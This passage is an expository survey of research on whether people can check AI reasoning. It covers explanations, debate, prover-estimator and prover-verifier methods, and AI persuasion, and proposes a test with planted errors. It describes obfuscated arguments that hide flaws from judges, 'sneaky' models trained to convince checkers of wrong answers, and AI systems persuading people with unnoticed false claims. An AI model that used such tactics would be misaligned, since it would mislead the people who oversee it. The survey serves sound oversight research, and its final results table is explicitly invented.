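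Such an argument looks much like a long honest one to a judge, because it differs only in having a few wrong steps. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge might spot the flaw in the RSA-2048 example, because a mistake in the proof of a standard test should be much easier to find than a factor. They found no comparable clue in the physics arguments they studied. They conclude that a long argument deserves trust only if it is small enough for someone to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

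### When explanations help

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps people decide whether to accept an AI system's answer only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. In one of the paper's examples, a system reports that a maze has a way out. If that is all it reports, a person has to solve the maze or trust the answer. If the system also draws the route, the person can quickly trace it. A route that runs through a wall does not prove the answer wrong, however, because the maze may have another way out.

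Fok and Weld compiled 29 results from studies of people who made decisions with AI advice. People and AI together did better than either alone in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer. Of the other 24 cases, 21 showed no such gain, and in the remaining three, people gained as much from the AI's answer and confidence score without an explanation. The pattern is suspiciously neat, since Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public. But it makes sense of many disappointing results. For example, a list of the words that led a system to call a hotel review fake may describe the system accurately, but it barely helps a reader judge whether the review is fake.

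Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) ran a similar test on written reasoning in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight hard science and mathematics problems each from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each problem came with an answer from DeepSeek-R1, and half the answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly. Each person saw one of five kinds of account.

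| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| After-the-fact case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning and one-sided explanations persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures support this only weakly. Written reasoning made people accept more right answers but no more wrong ones. Each figure is also based on about 100 judgments, so chance could easily produce a gap of up to 14 points. Every difference in the last column is within that range, including the apparent benefit of arguments for and against. Still, people accepted roughly half of the wrong answers whatever they saw.

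People were poor judges of whether they had understood. They found the one-sided explanations helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, compared with 56.5% for the written reasoning, even though a different model had written the one-sided explanations independently. When people found the written reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they did not, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

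Explanations did much better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which used questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People who saw only the AI's answer got 48.5% right, and those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5%. When the AI was wrong, the explanation raised people's accuracy from 27.5% to 47.5%. LSAT questions test reasoning more than outside knowledge, so readers can check an explanation against the question, as Fok and Weld's thesis would suggest. But the type of question can't fully account for the gain, because explanations by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%.

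Making people more suspicious of AI advice is not enough to help them judge it. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which prompts to stop and think made people rely less on wrong advice but did not make them better at deciding when to rely on it. The paper proposes scoring a justification by how well it helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. Raising that score required information from outside the model, and the kind of information needed depended on the field.

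### Missing steps, confident wording and length

Some errors in AI reasoning are much easier to notice than others. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one AI judgment about whether the conduct in an illustrated scenario was acceptable, along with step-by-step reasoning in which the researchers had often planted an error. People reported an error in 69% of the texts with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the texts that had none. People who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read reasoning without errors.

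Readers may overlook a missing step because there is no written claim to object to, and they may fill the gap without noticing. Sometimes they are right to fill it, so missing an omission is not always a failure. But omissions were also the most common error in unaltered model reasoning. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) warns that a text can be coherent from line to line and still skip a crucial step that only a strong model could supply.

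Confident wording seems to discourage scrutiny. In a study by Park and colleagues, participants reported errors in 40.5% of texts with words such as "definitely" and 50.4% of texts with words such as "might", although they trusted the system about equally. These rates include texts without errors, so some of the extra reports for the tentative texts may be false alarms.

Longer explanations may not help either. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 people to judge 15 AI answers to critical-thinking questions, seven of which had a wrong conclusion. They estimate that people caught 25% of the errors in short answers, 54% in medium ones and 31% in long ones. The longest answer had only 150 words. With seven errors spread over three lengths, the differences could easily come from the questions rather than the length, so the study can't establish a best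 length.

### Convinced without checking

Research on persuasion provides the clearest evidence that being convinced by an account is a poor sign of having checked it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations. On British policy questions, AI systems moved people's opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, although the debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations to a charity.

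The AI systems' persuasive advantage seems to come from the number of claims they make. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited one system to human message lengths and writing speeds, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters they had coached. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%.

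People hardly noticed when claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with people's impression that the other party had lied or made things up. Feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. Nobody had asked them to check anything, and someone reading a report has more time than someone in a chat. Still, feeling well informed after reading a dense AI-written report is not a substitute for checking it.

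### Dividing the argument

One remedy is to divide an argument into parts and state what each part assumes and establishes, so that different people can check different parts. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from software. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another objects that a certain function returns the wrong value. The first system traces the function line by line, and the second disputes a line that calls a shared library, until they disagree only about which version of the library is installed. A person can settle that without understanding the rest of the program.

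All the parts of a divided argument can be true while the whole is misleading, so Barnes and Christiano added a separate question about whether the parts together support the answer. Length can also become a problem again. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument an AI system can state briefly may become impossibly long once every step is simple enough for a person to judge.

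The software example also depends on a critic who knows where to look, and an obfuscated argument keeps the critic from knowing. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed a form of debate to handle such arguments. One system, the prover, divides its claim into parts, and another, the estimator, gives each part a probability of being true. The prover must then pick a part whose probability is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw that neither side can find, the estimator can give many parts low probabilities, and the prover won't be able to show which of them are unreasonable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average without using much more computation than a dishonest prover.

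However, this form of debate also rejects some correct arguments. Suppose all 100 steps of an argument are true and the estimator gives each a probability of 0.99. The whole argument then looks only 37% likely, yet the prover would struggle to show that 0.99 is too low for any one step. An honest prover therefore needs an argument that still holds if the probabilities change slightly. The proof concerns idealised debaters, and nobody has shown that the method works with human judges. Three of the paper's authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an earlier version.

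### Writing for the checker

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. When they first trained a model only to get the answers right, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, and people given 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them.

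Kirchner and colleagues then trained two models in repeated rounds:

1. A small model, the verifier, learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A larger model, the prover, learns two roles. In its "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that do.
3. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start again.

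Over the rounds of training, people became better at judging the helpful solutions, which suggests that what is easy for a small model to check is often easy for people too. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to judge, though Kirchner and colleagues caution that this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for right answers, a loss they call a legibility tax.

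*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) measured how large that loss can be. A model trained only to solve problems got 57.0% right, while one trained by a method similar to Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. The researchers propose leaving the solver unchanged and training a second model to rewrite its solutions for the checker. This kept accuracy at 56.9%, but they did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

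A human specialist can also do the rewriting, as mathematicians are now attempting with the enormous AI-written proofs of 2026. But specialists have little time, and someone has to compare the rewrite with the original, as with a translation into Lean. Experts can also find it hard to explain an answer to a layperson because, as Barnes and Christiano observe, they often know it through concepts and experience that they can't turn into a short series of steps. In the LSAT study, the experts' explanations helped people less than the language model's did.

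### Debate before a human judge

A reader who can't find the errors alone may do better with a second AI system that argues the other side. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. After a debate between two AI systems, their accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%. With a single AI adviser that argued for a randomly chosen side, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. In 140 sessions, the adviser argued for the wrong answer to a person who was initially right, and about half the time the person gave up the right answer.

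*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on obscure scientific and technical topics. About half of the participants started with a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while with a single adviser it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement is encouraging, but accuracy after the debate was still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. With only about 90 people in the debate group and 80 in the other, chance could explain the gap between their final scores. Combining several judges' answers in a vote weighted by confidence worked best, at 65.3%, and discussion among the judges brought no further improvement.

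Debate is less reliable with AI judges. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the drop may be due to chance. They also report that in earlier studies debate tended to help when the debaters could read a text the judge could not, and often failed to help otherwise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) found that debate helped AI judges only if the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge tested what it was told. When both conditions held, the judge did about as well as the critic. If people behave similarly, how useful a debate is depends heavily on how good the critic is.

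Debate also takes time. Rahman and colleagues' sessions averaged about 11 minutes per claim. At that rate, a report with 100 claims would take more than 18 hours.

### A test with planted errors

A team that wants to know whether an account helps its own readers can run a small experiment.

1. Specialists collect AI-written analyses whose conclusions they have already confirmed.
2. In half of them, the specialists plant one error that makes the conclusion wrong. They vary its position and type, and make sure to include missing steps.
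3. The AI system writes its usual account of every analysis, flawed or not.
4. The team randomly assigns readers to see the analyses with or without the accounts. The readers should resemble the people who will use the system, and they should not know how many analyses contain errors.
5. Readers report whether each analysis has an error and where. The team records errors caught, false alarms and time.

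The planted error must be in the analysis that both groups see, because the group without the account could not find an error that appeared only there. A reader should get credit only for pointing to the right place, since a vague suspicion may be a guess. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the team should add some mistakes the system itself has made.

Suppose the team tests two kinds of account and gets these invented results:

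| | Errors caught | False alarms | Difference | Minutes per analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No account | 30% | 10% | 20 points | 20 |
| Long explanation | 50% | 30% | 20 points | 35 |
| Account in separate parts | 50% | 12% | 38 points | 40 |

Readers caught more errors with the long explanation, but false alarms rose by just as much. The explanation may only have made readers more suspicious, which the team would miss if it counted only the errors caught. AI checkers can have the same problem. When Park and colleagues told models to look specifically for missing steps, the models found 90% of the omissions but also reported errors in half of the flawless texts.

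To detect a rise from 30% to 50% reliably, the team would need about 90 judgments of flawed analyses in each group, and more if each reader judges several. The results also have to be adjusted for how common errors are in practice. If one analysis in ten is wrong, then after a reader with the divided account finds no error, the probability that there is one is still

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.88} \approx 6\%.$$

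In the 40 minutes one reader takes with the divided account, the team could instead have two readers check the analysis without an account. If their judgments were independent, at least one of them would catch the error 51% of the time, slightly more often than the one reader with the divided account. But at least one would also raise a false alarm on 19% of the sound analyses, compared with 12% for the reader with the account. In this example, the account is therefore worth having mainly because it reduces false alarms.
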